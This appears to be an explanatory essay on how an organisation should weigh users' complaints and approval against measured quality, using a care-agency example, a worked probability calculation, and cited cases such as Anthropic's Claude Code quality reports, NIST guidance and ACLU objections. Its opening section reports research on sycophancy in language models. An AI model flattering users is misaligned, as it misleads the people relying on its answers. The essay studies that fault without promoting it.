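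Most sycophancy may not come from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers, before preference training began. Preference training then raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

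This is good evidence against blaming sycophancy in general on users' preferences. It doesn't rule out thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a cause in the GPT-4o case, because these were small models and none of the comparisons tested the effect of adding live product ratings as a reward.

### Why a complaint can be worth more than praise

The weaknesses in the argument from approval apply less to complaints. A carer can approve of a bad round because she didn't notice the problem, didn't want to mention it or enjoyed the early finish. A carer who reports that Mrs Hale got her insulin two hours late has noticed a specific fault that the manager can check.

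Suppose 70% of the program's rounds are good for the clients. Carers approve of 90% of the good rounds and 60% of the bad ones, and complain about the rest. The chance that a round is good is then:

if the carer approves: 0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 78%

if the carer complains: 0.7 × 0.1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 37%

Approval raises the chance only from 70% to 78%, while a complaint lowers it to 37%. OpenAI likewise writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If carers complained about almost everything, their rare praise would be better evidence than their complaints.

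### Faults that users found before the tests did

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem. The company eventually traced the complaints to three changes.

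One fault was a bug that made the assistant keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Another fault was an instruction to write shorter answers, which had caused no problems in weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance. The company says it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent in reports or posted specific, reproducible examples.

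The remaining change was different. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster, and its tests had correctly predicted slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users told the company that they would rather wait for better results, a preference that the tests could not have revealed.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar case from the year before, when users began to notice infrastructure bugs in early August. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

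These cases show that users can find real faults that tests miss, but not how often users' complaints are right, because a company is more likely to publish a detailed account when complaints lead it to a bug.

They do support NIST's reason for consulting people outside the development team. Under Measure 4.1, its Playbook notes that testers may struggle to judge a system's effects where people use it, and that risks and impacts are "often best described by end users" and others whom the output may affect. At the care agency, the phone log may show that a carer arrived at 9:05, but the agency may need to ask the client to learn that she was too rushed to help him wash.

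### Whether consultation is enough

Users can describe a problem without having the power to get it fixed. NIST's draft framework of August 2022 gave end users and affected people an "important consultative role". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) objected that this was too little and that affected communities should be key decision-makers. It also wanted people to be able to refuse evaluation by an algorithm without penalty, correct false information, and contest both individual decisions and the use of the system. It asked for more guidance on whether an organisation should build a system at all.

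The Playbook still mostly describes consultation. Under Measure 1.3, organisations consult users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation that wants to use the system also decides how much to consult them.

One reply to the ACLU is that participation can't replace measurement. Even if the care agency's clients voted that visits were punctual, a third of the visits could still be late, and clients who had never had a late visit couldn't know that. NIST, too, treats people's accounts as an addition to measurements.

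The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the ACLU's objection, which is about who decides what to do about the facts. The ACLU didn't propose to settle facts by vote, and the same letter asks for more ongoing measurement of AI systems. The log can show how late visits are, but not whether clients should accept a later breakfast so that the agency can take on more people. Clients have a much better claim to decide that than the maker of the program. An organisation that consults people can also ignore their warnings, as OpenAI did with its own expert testers.

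### The four combinations

An organisation that has both users' opinions and a measurement can find itself in any of four positions.

| Users' opinion | Measured quality | What to infer | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The system probably works for what users and tests cover | Keep using it, and look for what neither covers |
| Good | Bad | Users may be missing errors or rating something else, or the measurement may be wrong | Hold off expanding it, and check some cases by hand |
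| Bad | Good | The tests may be missing a fault, or users may be mistaken or want a different trade-off | Collect specific complaints and try to reproduce them |
| Bad | Bad | There is probably a real problem | Limit or withdraw the system, and find out whether both point to the same fault |

When users' opinions and the measurements are both good, there may still be a problem that neither reveals. OpenAI was in this position before it released the GPT-4o update. At the care agency, the program might leave a new client off every round. No carer would complain about a visit she had never heard of, and the log would show no late arrival. The manager could find such gaps by comparing the rounds with the list of clients, and by asking the few people who are unhappy what bothers them.

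METR's 2025 trial found favourable opinions but poor measured results. The manager shouldn't buy the program for other branches just because carers like it, but she shouldn't dismiss their opinion. It may be good evidence of something else, such as less stressful days, which she would want to keep while fixing the late visits. She should also show carers the figures, since they may not know how late their visits are.

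When users are unhappy but the measurements are good, it is better to look for a fault before concluding that users need training, as Anthropic's cases show. An average can hide a fault. For example, if 95% of visits are on time but the late ones are mostly for insulin, the carers are right to be alarmed. The manager should ask for names and dates and check those visits. If a thorough search finds nothing, she can show carers the evidence, because their distrust may lead them to change good rounds. But if they think the visits are too short, a punctuality figure doesn't show whether they are right.

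When the carers' opinions and the program's results are both bad, the manager should still check that they concern the same problem. Carers may be complaining about missed breaks while the log shows late visits, and fixing one could make the other worse. She should also compare the program with whatever would replace it. If 40% of visits were late when the office planned the rounds by hand, and fewer are late now, going back would make things worse for clients.

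### When the measurement is wrong

A measurement can be wrong because it leaves out people it should have included, as METR's follow-up did. It can also record something other than what the organisation wants to know. The agency's log is supposed to show when a carer arrives, but carers may tap the phone only after they have helped the client out of bed. In that case, many of the visits logged as late started on time, and the carers were right.

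To settle this, the manager needs evidence that doesn't come from surveys or the log. She could choose 20 visits logged as late at random each week and ring the clients the same day to ask when the carer came. If 17 of the 20 say the carer was on time, the manager should correct the log before changing the program. If 17 say the carer was late, the manager can trust the log on this point and ask the carers what they like about the rounds.
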